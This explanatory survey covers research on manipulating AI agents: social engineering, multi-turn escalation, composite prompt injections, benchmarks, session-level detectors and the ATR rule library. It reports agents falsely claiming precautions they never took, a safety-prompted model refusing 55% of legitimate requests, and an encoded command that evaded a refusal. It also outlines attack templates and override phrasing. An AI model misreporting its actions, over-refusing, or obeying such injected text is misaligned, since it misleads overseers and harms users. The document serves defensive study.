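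Models still differed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email adapted to any of the six models, while Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 missed some and complied with some. If the pattern holds, a detector that looks for officials and deadlines will mostly catch emails that the better models already handle.

### Are models fooled "like people"?

Meincke and colleagues call models "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure as people do despite lacking human experience. Showing that models behave like people does not establish that they do so for the same reasons.

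There is good evidence that status sways models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the description of a source giving a wrong answer. Models accepted the answer more often when the source sounded more authoritative. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that higher-status speakers persuaded agents more often. The bias was smaller in larger models but present in all of them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect.

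The studies that test people and agents on the same manipulation disagree about whether agents are more susceptible. They use dark patterns, which are web designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns worked on people 31% to 33% of the time and on agents more than 70% of the time. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people and five agents avoided them at comparable rates.

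The evidence for similar causes is weaker. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared six agents with 22 people on 16 designs. Both groups failed on many of the same designs, but people failed through habit and quick scanning, while agents failed because they put finishing the task first. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box that shared the user's information and left it ticked. The explanation for the agents' failures comes from what they wrote about their choices, which may not be what drove them.

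All six agents in that study resisted false urgency and social proof, usually without recognising either as manipulation. One of them was Browser Use running GPT-4o, which gave in to urgency 83% of the time in AgentBait. A difference in the tasks would explain the different results better than a human-like sensitivity to pressure. An agent that picks the first reasonable product can ignore a countdown, but AgentBait often put the harmful step in a pop-up or form field that the agent encountered while completing its task.

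*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small open models on medical questions with misleading hints attributed to people of varying expertise. In a late layer of each network, hints from high-status sources overwrote the signs of the correct answer, and letting the model reason in writing only partly reversed this. The study shows where in the network the effect occurs, but does not settle whether it resembles deference in a person.

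Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to models confusing one speaker with another, an explanation that doesn't require social psychology. When forged text sounded like a model's own reasoning, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

The right defence depends on why models comply. If they have learned to defer, training them to recognise pressure should help. That training will not be enough if they comply because they cannot finish the task without a harmful step, and the 55.0% in the course-registration test suggests that this is often the reason.

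### Checking authority outside the text

A check that does not depend on a message's wording can help in both cases. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions that a persuasive message tends to merge: who sent it, whether evidence supports its claims, and whether the user has permitted the action. A sender can be truthful about his identity and still request something the user has not permitted.

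Boots tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in simulated briefing tasks where another agent pushed for steps the user had not approved. The model requested the unapproved action every time, with or without a claim of authority, so the test could hardly have shown an effect from adding one. Invoking an earlier, narrower agreement raised the rate of unapproved requests from 43.3% to 96.7%.

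In Boots's comparison of defences, 47.5% of attacks led to an unapproved request even though the model always had the sender's authenticated identity. Showing the model where each report came from raised the figure to 76.25%, and the experiment does not explain why. Trusted checks of the evidence, combined with instructions to stay within the user's permissions, lowered it to 15%. A gateway outside the model compared every request with the user's actual permissions and blocked any that exceeded them. Boots tested only one model, but in AgentBait, too, having the right information did not ensure that a model acted on it, as a fact that exposed the lie barely helped.

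Suppose the stranger in the email example signs his message as the chief executive. The harness, not the model, should establish who sent it by comparing the address and the mail system's records with the company directory. A message from an outside address fails this check, however convincing the signature. Passing the check proves little, because an attacker may have taken over the chief executive's account. Even a genuine email from her is only data to an assistant that works for someone else.

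The harness therefore also has to check permission. The user asked for a summary, so the harness can let the assistant read mail but block it from sending any. If she wants the assistant to send notes, she or her company has to record in advance who may receive them. The harness must then compare each outgoing message's recipient and attachment with that record. If the record doesn't cover a message, the harness can pause and show her the real address and file, and she can phone the chief executive before approving. AgentBait introduces a defence called SUPERVISOR that also compares actions with the user's task, partly using a language model.

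These checks require someone to keep the list of recipients up to date, and they delay genuine urgent requests. They give little protection to a user who approves every prompt out of habit. If a user makes a broad request, such as asking the agent to deal with all her mail, the harness also has no clear limit to enforce.

Restricting an assistant's permissions does not protect against a lie that leads to no forbidden action, such as a supplier's false claim that a disputed invoice is settled. To check the claim, the assistant would have to look up the invoice in the company's accounts. If it has no access to them, it should attribute the claim to the supplier instead of stating it as fact.

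## Requests that escalate over several steps

An attacker who expects a refusal can use the foot-in-the-door technique, beginning with something small and working up to the real objective.

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, tested whether householders in Palo Alto, California, were more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. In one experiment, a caller asked women a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. In another experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly road-safety sign on the front lawn. Only 17% agreed when nobody had approached them before, but 76% agreed if they had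 earlier accepted a small sign on the same subject. Nearly half agreed when the small request had been about a different subject or had been to sign a petition, even though a different person made the large request.

The foot-in-the-door effect is less dependable than its reputation suggests. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Meta-analyses tend to find small effects.

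Chatbots can be especially susceptible to requests that escalate over several steps. In the jailbreak tests by Meincke and colleagues, this technique raised compliance more than any other. Attackers had already been using it for some time. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a jailbreak called Crescendo, in which the user opens with a harmless question on a related topic and builds each later request on what the model has just written. The user barely mentions the forbidden objective, so a filter on the user's messages has little to detect. The researchers compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique.

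Some multi-turn jailbreaks that look like gradual persuasion may work only because the attacker gets more chances. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues, who found that multi-turn jailbreaks do about as well as repeated tries at a single-turn attack.

### When each step can be an action

A chatbot manipulated over ten messages produces harmful text at the end, whereas an agent may have sent money by the third message, and a refusal at the tenth does not recover it. Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read the customer list and to email a supplier, but not to send the supplier the list. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes the general point that harmful intent may become apparent only when earlier requests and tool calls are considered together. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues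 (2026) turned single harmful tasks into sequences of requests to tool-using agents, and attack success rose by 16% on average.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle money. It simulated more than 30 apps for payments, shopping, work, travel and other parts of daily life, and used 320 scenarios written with advice from anti-fraud specialists, half in Chinese and half in English. In each scenario, GPT-5.4 played a con artist who posed as someone the user trusted and made escalating requests for money or private information. The con artist could send messages but could not alter the system prompt or tool results, so every harmful step was the agent's own decision. An attack succeeded only if the agent transferred money or leaked credentials without authorisation.

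Every one of the 11 models failed at least some of the time. The table gives results for a selection on the Chinese scenarios.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Average loss per task | Suspicious claims checked | Actions falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 9.5% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | ¥0 | 15.8% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 17.9% | 195 |
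| GLM-5 | 61.8% | ¥1,932 | 15.3% | 187 |
| GLM-5 with a safety prompt | 36.9% | ¥722 | 31.8% | 221 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B after the researchers' training | 38.8% | ¥562 | 24.7% | 37 |

In English, attack success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4% across ten models, not including GPT-6. GPT-5.4 did much worse in English, at 43.1%, while Gemini 3.1 did better, at 38.8% compared with 52.5%. A low rate in one language is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

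Agents repeatedly failed by judging each request separately. After agreeing to a trivial payment, they made far larger ones without considering how the requests added up. The con artists also used impersonation, urgency and emotional pressure, so the success rates do not isolate the effect of escalation. In a variant of the test that hints at this effect, the con artist also inserted open commands to ignore the rules. Qwen3-8B gave in about as often as before (86.2%), but its average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. He and colleagues think the commands interrupted the escalation, because the agent either paid a small sum at once or refused altogether.

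Attack success rose sharply at the difficulty level where the agent could no longer contact anyone to check a story. The con artist also knew much more about the user at that level, and either change could explain the rise. The researchers conclude that the ability to check is the main defence, but agents seldom checked even when they could.

The last column of the table counts cases where an agent said it had done something, such as calling the police, without using any tool. Someone who graded only the agents' replies would have credited them with precautions they never took. Adding a safety prompt to GLM-5 made it safer but also increased these false claims. GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt was almost immune, but it refused 55% of legitimate requests in a separate test, up from 45% without the prompt.

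The proposed defence, META-SEA, trains the agent against an attacker that keeps inventing new scenarios and records what worked. At each step, the agent earns a reward for checking a claim and loses reward for a dangerous action, and it receives a further reward or penalty at the end. After this training, Qwen3-8B completed 87.5% of legitimate tasks and refused 5%. The step-by-step rewards seem to matter, because when the researchers rewarded whole conversations instead, the share of claims checked fell from 25.2% to 14.2% on a smaller test set. Attack success was 40% after five rounds of training and 45% after seven, so longer training did not keep helping. The con artist still succeeded against the best version in more than a third of the Chinese scenarios.

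### Reminding an agent of what it agreed to

In the Qwen3-4B experiments described earlier, Boots isolated one tactic and found that invoking a narrow agreement more than doubled the rate of unapproved requests. The model had accepted the same agreement in both conditions, so the increase measures the effect of being reminded of it. Freedman and Fraser's work on the similar foot-in-the-door tactic measured the effect of having agreed at all.

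The nearest equivalent to their comparison had the opposite result. The model made the unapproved request in all 60 runs when there was no earlier exchange, and less often when there was a prior agreement. The agreement may have made the model more careful because it included a promise to mark claims as verified only when records supported them. Boots warns that this comparison cannot isolate a cause because it changed the whole preceding conversation. In a further condition, where the model only acknowledged the other agent's message, it made an unapproved request in four of 60 runs. This low figure does not indicate good judgement, because the model also did none of the work it was supposed to delegate.

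A false claim can also outlast the conversation in which an agent accepted it, through shared reports or through poisoned memory. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, followed such claims through a network of 12 agents, all running the same small model. The experiments did not test appeals to earlier agreements, but they did test several remedies and suspected causes:

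- Agents wrongly verified a claim 78.3% of the time when several publishers repeated it and 75.0% when one did, a difference that could be chance.
- Letting agents publish their reports did not spread errors further, although they could still pass material on privately.
- After a correction, agents that kept their conversation history reached a correct, supported decision 51.7% of the time, and agents with a cleared history 47.5%.
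- Corrections that named the later reports built on the false claim left 8.1% of decisions invalid, compared with 14.4% for corrections that named only the original source.

Clearing the conversation had no demonstrated benefit here, although it is an obvious remedy for an agent that someone has misled step by step. Correcting the facts also did not restore the limits on what agents could do. In every group that had started from misleading material, all 90 coordinating agents still requested an action the user had not approved, and a gateway outside the model blocked those requests.

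### Adding up suspicion over a session

Most filters score one message at a time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the sessions they miss as those that are harmful as a whole but in which every message scores below the alarm threshold, while a score that includes the session history would cross its own threshold.

Suppose a detector gives each message a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.7. An attack whose six messages score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 never triggers the alarm. Averaging the scores does not help, because an average cannot exceed the highest score. Adding them up causes false alarms, because any threshold low enough to catch this attack, which totals 2.5, would also flag 30 innocent messages scoring 0.1 each, which total 3.0.

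A better method subtracts what a harmless message normally scores before adding. *SafeDream (2026)* uses a version of this called CUSUM, which dates from 1954. In simplified form, the running total after message t is

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + s_t − κ)

where s_t is the message's score and κ is the usual score of harmless messages. The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long innocent stretch cannot build up credit for an attacker to spend later. (*SafeDream* first converts the scores to log-odds, which gives very high and very low scores more weight.) With κ at 0.2, three invented sessions look like this:

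| Session | Message scores | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating attack | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bookkeeper paying the month's bills | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 |

If the alarm threshold for the total is also 0.7, the detector flags the attack at the fifth message. It also flags the bookkeeper at her fourth, because each of her requests involves money and looks slightly risky. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would avoid flagging her, but it would delay detection of the attack until the sixth message, when the money may be gone.

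### How session-level detectors have done in tests

Corll built a detector that needs no language model, so it could run on every request with little compute. Rule libraries often lack multi-turn analysis, but this detector combines rule matches across a conversation. It starts with the highest score of any message, then adds 0.45 times the share of messages that matched a rule and 0.15 for each additional category of match. Rising scores and near-identical retries increase the total further. Four messages that each score 0.5 average below the blocking threshold of 0.7, but their combined score is 0.95.

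In a test on 10,654 conversations, the detector caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Many of the false alarms were role-play, fiction or discussions of what AI can do. Of the conversations it flagged, 81.5% were attacks, but that share depends on how common attacks are, and they made up more than 5% of the test. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 13 false alarms for every attack caught.

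The recall figure is also generous, partly because Corll assembled nearly all the attack conversations from sentences that fitted the rules' categories. The detector caught none of the attacks in two other collections, one of Crescendo-style attacks and one of social engineering. A session-level detector would be most useful against these attacks, but Corll excluded both collections from the main results because such attacks use innocent language, which rules of this kind cannot detect.

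Mishra and colleagues' detector instead uses the meaning of the conversation. It tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less. They trained it on artificial conversations and tested it on 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats of the same length. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat about 92% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, a general safety model that reads the conversation, the figure was 99.7%.

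Ranking attacks above harmless chats is easier than choosing the score that should trigger an alarm. A threshold carried over from another dataset wrongly flagged every ordinary chat. One trained model wrongly flagged 11.6% to 20% of ordinary chats, and another flagged none. *THRD (2026)*, a study of another multi-turn detector, likewise found that avoiding false alarms was harder than catching attacks. Test sets can hide this problem. In one that Mishra and colleagues examined, every attack had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly.

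The most informative test on agents with tools is of DART, a detector that reads the agent's internal activations (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*). After each new message or tool result, DART measures how far the activations have moved in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, and adds up these movements. Ordinary work, such as switching between tools or getting further into a task, also moves the activations and can move them enough to hide the effect of one or two malicious passages. The researchers therefore removed the directions in which activations usually move during harmless sessions.

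DART was tested on six open models and two benchmarks. In ASEval, about a quarter of the steps in an attack session carry malicious instructions. The plain total caught 7% to 40% of these attacks across the models, and the corrected total caught 60% to 85%, with no false alarms. The rates look like multiples of one fortieth, which suggests about 40 harmless sessions per model. With no false alarms in 40 sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. On the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where every message advances the attack, DART caught every attack but flagged 12% of harmless sessions on average, from none for Qwen3-8B to 28% for Mistral-24B.

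An alarm does not stop the agent, so DART adds a reminder that identifies the suspicious passage and instructs the agent not to continue. With these reminders, attack success fell from 84% to 25% on the benchmark by Li and colleagues and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. Some models complied despite the warning. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the agent's final reply was a refusal, but in tests by He and colleagues, agents' replies were a poor indication of what they had done.

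## Attacks that combine several techniques in one text

An attacker can use several techniques in a single message. For example, one email can imitate a system notice, claim to come from the user and include a command. Security writers call such a text a composite attack or a mixed payload.

"Mixed" can also mean hostile text placed among genuine content. The restructuring email sent to ChatGPT worked this way, since most of it was routine. The term can also describe an attack split across several inputs. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one web page gave the coding agent Devin instructions for the first half of a data leak and sent it to a second page for the rest. A filter that checks each page separately may find nothing serious in either.

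### AgentDojo's message from the "user"

The composite that researchers have reused most comes from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and planted a standard message in the data the agent would read. Damianakis and Psounis break the message down by the PIAtlas classes:

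| Part of the message | Class |
|---|---|
| A tag around the text that presents it as a notice to the model | Structural spoofing |
| A claim, in ordinary prose, to be the user | Social engineering |
| An extra step to complete before the user's task, flagged as important | Instruction manipulation |

The message clearly outperformed three simpler ones on GPT-4o, but it was not the best in every case. Picking the best of the four for each case raised success by about another 10%. The attack succeeded 45.8% of the time when it named neither the user nor the model, 47.7% when it named both correctly, and about 23% when it got either name wrong.

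Current models mostly resist this message. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models resisted it in all 20 banking cases without any added defence. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), it failed against every model tested, with 40 runs per model on ten AgentDojo tasks. Each of those models was more likely to act on a plain instruction from another person in the user's records. Developers have had time to train against the template because it has been public since 2024, whereas a plain request has no fixed wording to train against.

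### Whether combining techniques helps the attacker

Evidence is mixed on whether combining techniques makes an attack more effective. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), a combined attack beat each single strategy on average across ten models, with a few exceptions. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) tested a combined attack on three small open models and found no advantage over the best single technique (86% against 88%, 100% against 100%, and 92% against 95%). The best single technique already succeeded at least 88% of the time on each model, which left little room for improvement. *AttackEval* (2026) reports a large gain from pairing two complementary strategies.

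Chang and colleagues tested 40 original AgentDojo cases on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none succeeded. They then rewrote each case to have three properties, one of which was staying on the subject of the user's task, and seven (17.5%) succeeded. Because they changed all three properties together, the result does not show whether the increase came from the combination or mostly from one property.

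### What public attack collections contain

Damianakis and Psounis built PICorpus from twenty public datasets to find out how often attacks combine techniques. They surveyed datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and kept those that labelled their attacks in some form and that anyone could download and redistribute. Almost half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, and removing them left 444,498 distinct attack instructions.

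Many of these texts share a template and differ only in the payload, the words that state what the attacker wants. The two researchers therefore replaced payloads with a placeholder where they could and labelled 8,663 templates. These were all 4,663 "curated" templates, which come from 13 benchmarks, and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the templates and had to quote the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations appear word for word in the templates. In the first author's check of 300 templates, the model's set of classes matched exactly for 87% of them, but its set of finer techniques matched exactly for only 56%. Findings about classes are therefore more reliable than findings about techniques.

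The median curated template uses two classes and three techniques. About 38% of the templates use one class, 77% use one or two, and none uses more than five. Instruction manipulation appears in 99%, which is unsurprising because PIAtlas counts even a bare command as instruction manipulation. Of the 252 curated templates that use obfuscation, only four use it alone.

Agent Security Bench (ASB) strongly affects these figures because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates. These were made by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and they cover only two classes. Judging by the published counts, about 59% of the remaining templates use one or two classes, so the typical attack is somewhat more mixed than the headline figure suggests.

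A benchmark can be large and still cover few kinds of attack, as ASB does. The agent benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) each cover two to four of the six classes, and none includes scenario framing. CyberSecEval covers all six with 154 templates. A good score on one of the agent benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how well a defence handles the classes that benchmark omits.

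Covering each kind of attack separately is not enough either. Chang and colleagues classified attacks by nine binary properties, such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether it tries to alter the agent's memory. Each of the 36 pairs of properties has four possible combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations. Nine benchmarks together left 19 of these (13%) untested, including 15 of the 36 in which both properties take their less common value.

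### Attackers who faced live defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks from people trying to beat working defences, whereas benchmark authors usually write their attacks in advance. Participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send a particular message to an outside address. The assistant ran on one of two small models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts and produced 208,095 distinct texts.

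The organisers protected the assistant with spotlighting, a text classifier, a probe that read changes in a model's internal activations, a language model acting as judge, or all four at once. Participants knew in general terms how each defence worked. After every attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the mail tool correctly. They could try again without penalty.

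Damianakis and Psounis found that the competition's first-phase texts differ greatly from those in the benchmarks. The middle column below excludes ASB and was calculated from their published counts.

| Class | Curated templates | Curated without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
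| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

The gaps in faked structure and obfuscation are large with or without ASB. Excluding ASB shrinks the gap in social engineering from 37 points to 15, so much of that gap reflects the make-up of one benchmark. Labelling errors have a smaller effect. Correcting for them with the human-labelled sample lowers the competition's shares to 63% for obfuscation and 59% for social engineering.

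Attackers who can watch a detector at work have a reason to hide the words it looks for. But the defences may not explain the whole difference, because the competition had no comparison group attacking an undefended assistant and all participants had the same narrow task. The labelled sample also over-represents emails that got the assistant to call its mail tool.

Attacks from the competition still sometimes worked on newer models. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, 22.8% worked on GPT-5 with high reasoning, a model that had failed at most 0.2% of the time on standard agent benchmarks. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the strategies participants had used. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

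### Thirteen attacks on real products

Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 attacks on real products that researchers disclosed from 2024 to 2026. The products include Slack AI, GitHub Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT's Atlas browser. Only three attacks used three classes, and none used more. Four used only instruction manipulation in their basic form, although two of these had variants that added another class.

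| Class | Incidents, of 13 | Including documented variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 13 | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 5 | 6 |
| Social engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 2 | 2 |
| Output coercion | 2 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 1 | 2 |

In several of the incidents, the attacker hid the text from human reviewers, but the model received it as ordinary words, so PIAtlas classifies the hiding as delivery rather than obfuscation.

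Obfuscation was therefore common in the competition but rare in the incidents, possibly because many of the products had no detector that made it necessary. But 13 cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and they disproportionately involve products connected to tools.

These counts show how common each class is in a collection, not how dangerous it is. Shares in the curated datasets reflect what the builders chose to write, while those in the competition data reflect what entrants tried, and fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions achieved the full objective. Public collections over-represent English and email assistants, and some of the largest collections remain private. A class that is rare in PICorpus could still do serious harm, as plain commands in well-chosen places did in several of the incidents.

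### What mixing means for detection

An attack that combines several techniques gives a detector more chances to catch it. Suppose a text has three suspicious parts and the detector has a separate rule for each, with one match enough to hold the message for review. If each rule detects its part half the time, independently of the others, the detector catches the text 87.5% of the time. Using more rules also produces more false alarms. If each rule flags 2% of harmless messages, the three together may flag up to 6%.

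The competition offers some evidence that effective attacks are easier to detect. In the first phase, about 183,000 submissions triggered a detector and 180,000 did not. The organisers ran both groups through the assistant, which called the mail tool for 19% of the flagged emails and 4% of the others. Attackers seem to have given up some effectiveness against the model to get past the detector. The comparison is imperfect because attempts against spotlighting, which has no detector, counted as undetected, and some participants sent harmless emails just to see how the defences reacted.

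Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its mail tool. The text classifier caught 60%, the language-model judge caught 99.4%, and an ensemble of both with two activation probes caught 99.8%. On second-phase attacks, which participants wrote against stronger defences, the same classifier caught only 43%. At the settings used in the competition, the combined detectors also flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the Enron archive, twice the rate of the judge alone. The organisers consider this too high for real use without further tuning.

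Obfuscation can defeat all three rules at once because it can change the words in every other part of the attack. If an attacker encodes the whole message, recall drops from 87.5% to zero. The model may still be able to read the message because, as Chang and colleagues point out, an agent can understand languages and encodings that a small detector cannot. They also describe a published attack in which Claude refused a destructive command in plain text but carried out an encoded version.

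For this reason, the labelling procedure in PIAtlas decodes hidden text before applying any other test. A detector also needs to decode first, and rule engines partly do this when they normalise text. After decoding, the false system notice and the claim to be the user are visible again, and any of the three rules can match. The encoding may itself be a warning sign, since people rarely encode their messages to colleagues, though ordinary emails do contain encoded attachments and links.

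Besides encoding, PIAtlas classes as obfuscation translating a request, replacing the words that give it away, and burying it in irrelevant text. Decoding can't undo these other techniques because they don't use a code, so a detector has to recognise the request's meaning.

Decoding does not solve the problems raised by the other senses of "mixed". When a message is mostly genuine, a detector that gives it one overall score may miss the hostile sentence. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this but discards the context that makes a routine-looking request suspicious. An attack split across pages needs a detector that keeps track of earlier pages, like those that score whole sessions. Of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues compared, only StepJack specifically studies attacks split in this way.

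## Rule libraries that match known attack wording

The most direct way to recognise an attack is to compare it with known attacks. Antivirus software has done this for decades, and several projects now maintain collections of attack text aimed at AI agents for the same purpose.

### From files and logs to agents

Rule libraries for prompt injection are modeled on two older formats, YARA and Sigma. YARA is a language for describing malicious files. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or code and specifies which of them a file must contain to match, so an analyst who finds a new virus can publish a rule that anyone can use to scan for it. Sigma, which dates from 2017, does the same for logs, the records that computers keep of logins, commands and network connections.

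Some defenders apply these collections directly to agents. Truong-Le and colleagues gathered 115,209 rules from YARA collections and a Microsoft tool for their detector of malicious skills, and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. They treated a match only as evidence for a later stage, because these tools scan for suspicious patterns in general rather than malicious skills in particular. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a scanner with 530 patterns, 102 of them imported from Sigma. The patterns only locate suspicious passages, and a language model then decides whether the skill is malicious.

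Borrowed rules work on skills because malicious skills often contain commands or code, but they are much less useful against an email that persuades an agent to do something. *agent-threat-rules*, the guide to Agent Threat Rules (ATR), an open rule library for AI agents, points out that neither YARA nor Sigma was designed for the text that passes between a model and its tools. ATR uses a format made for that text.

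### One email through a rule engine

A rule engine is the program that applies the rules. Suppose the stranger who wants the meeting notes adds a line telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, and types part of that line in unusual Unicode letters with extra spaces.

The engine first normalises the email, converting it to a standard form. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the engine that replaces variant characters with ordinary ones, collapses repeated spaces and decodes passages in common encodings. Without this step, every rule would need a separate pattern for each way of typing the same words. However, normalising only undoes the tricks that the developer thought of.

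The engine then compares the email with each rule. Most rules contain a regular expression, a pattern that can include alternatives and optional words. For example, the expression "cancel (my|the) (last )?order" matches four phrases, including "cancel my order" and "cancel the last order". It does not match "I no longer want what I bought". The stranger's extra line matches a rule for attempts to override instructions.

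Next, the engine scores the matches. The detector in *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a study of attacks on agents, records each match's rule, location, wording and severity, then combines the matches into one score. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes an engine that checks agents' actions and bases its verdict on the most severe match. Several weak matches can add up to an alarm when they are combined, but a long harmless document is also more likely to contain several.

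Finally, the engine acts on the score. Ahmed and colleagues' engine can pass the text on with a warning for later checks, replace the suspicious passage with a placeholder, or block the whole message. Zhao and colleagues' engine can also send the message to a person for review.

If nothing matches, AgentTrust allows the action by default, although a user can change this to a review. The default matters because the stranger's original email only asked for the notes and contained no stock attack phrase, so an engine looking for such phrases would let it through.

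### An ATR rule, field by field

The ATR guide uses its first rule, "System Prompt Override Attempt", as an example. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in this rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ATR-2026-00001 | Appears in every alert, so that people can look up the rule |
| Status | Stable | Keeps draft and retired rules switched off in production unless the user opts in |
| Severity | High | Ranks the match on a five-level scale from informational to critical |
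| Input inspected | Messages exchanged with tools | Keeps this rule from running on skill files, which have their own rules |
| Pattern | A regular expression for one stock phrase that tells a model to disregard what came before | Triggers the rule, whatever the capitalisation |
| Test cases | One attack and one harmless sentence | Show that the rule fires when it should and stays silent when it should |
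| References | Entries in threat lists from OWASP and MITRE, a US research organisation | Connect the alert to established descriptions of the threat |

The attack in the test cases contains the stock phrase word for word. The harmless sentence is a request to ignore a typo in an earlier message, so it shares words with the attack but not the phrase. An experimental rule needs at least one test case of each kind, and a stable rule needs at least five.

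### How rules are proposed and maintained

Anyone can propose a rule by posting a description of an attack and one example on the project's GitHub site. A bot turns the post into a draft and queues it for someone to write the pattern. According to Agent Threat Rules, contributors who write the whole rule themselves must include test cases, link the rule to an OWASP or MITRE entry, and pass a check that the library as a whole has not become worse at detecting attacks. People can also report a way around a rule or a harmless text that triggers one, and the project turns confirmed reports into new test cases.

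Rules can also be created automatically. Scanners send anonymised reports of suspicious text to a central service, and after three independent confirmations a language model reviews the case. The resulting rule can reach all users within an hour, even if it is mistaken.

Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. A few days later, in May 2026, its Copilot coding agent submitted four test examples, written on the assumption that ATR could detect attacks on those vulnerabilities. ATR published two new rules a little over two hours later, but they matched only two of the four examples.

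The project depends heavily on one person, Adam Lin. He built ATR alone in 60 days with AI coding tools, checking each rule himself. He also founded PanGuard, a company that sells a product based on ATR. A steering committee is planned but did not exist in June. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit copies the rules every week, and Cisco and Gen Digital, the owner of Norton, have added them to their own tools. According to ATR's own guide, corporate sponsors see the reliance on a single maintainer as the biggest risk.

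### What ATR catches

ATR publishes its recall on each test set by version, including the poor results. The sizes and figures below come from Agent Threat Rules for May and June 2026.

| Test set | Contents | Recall, version 3.0 (May) | Recall, version 3.5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, collected jailbreaks (650) | Jailbreaks that people shared online | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all families (3,475) | Many kinds of attack on models | 38.5% | 38.3% |
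| HackAPrompt (4,780) | Direct injections from a competition | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| "PINT" (850) | Injections and harmless texts | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| PromptInject (1,080) | Direct injections | 0% | 0% |
| PromptBench (3,280) | Prompts altered to make models err | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench (520) | Harmful requests | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench (400) | Harmful requests | 2.5% | 2.8% |
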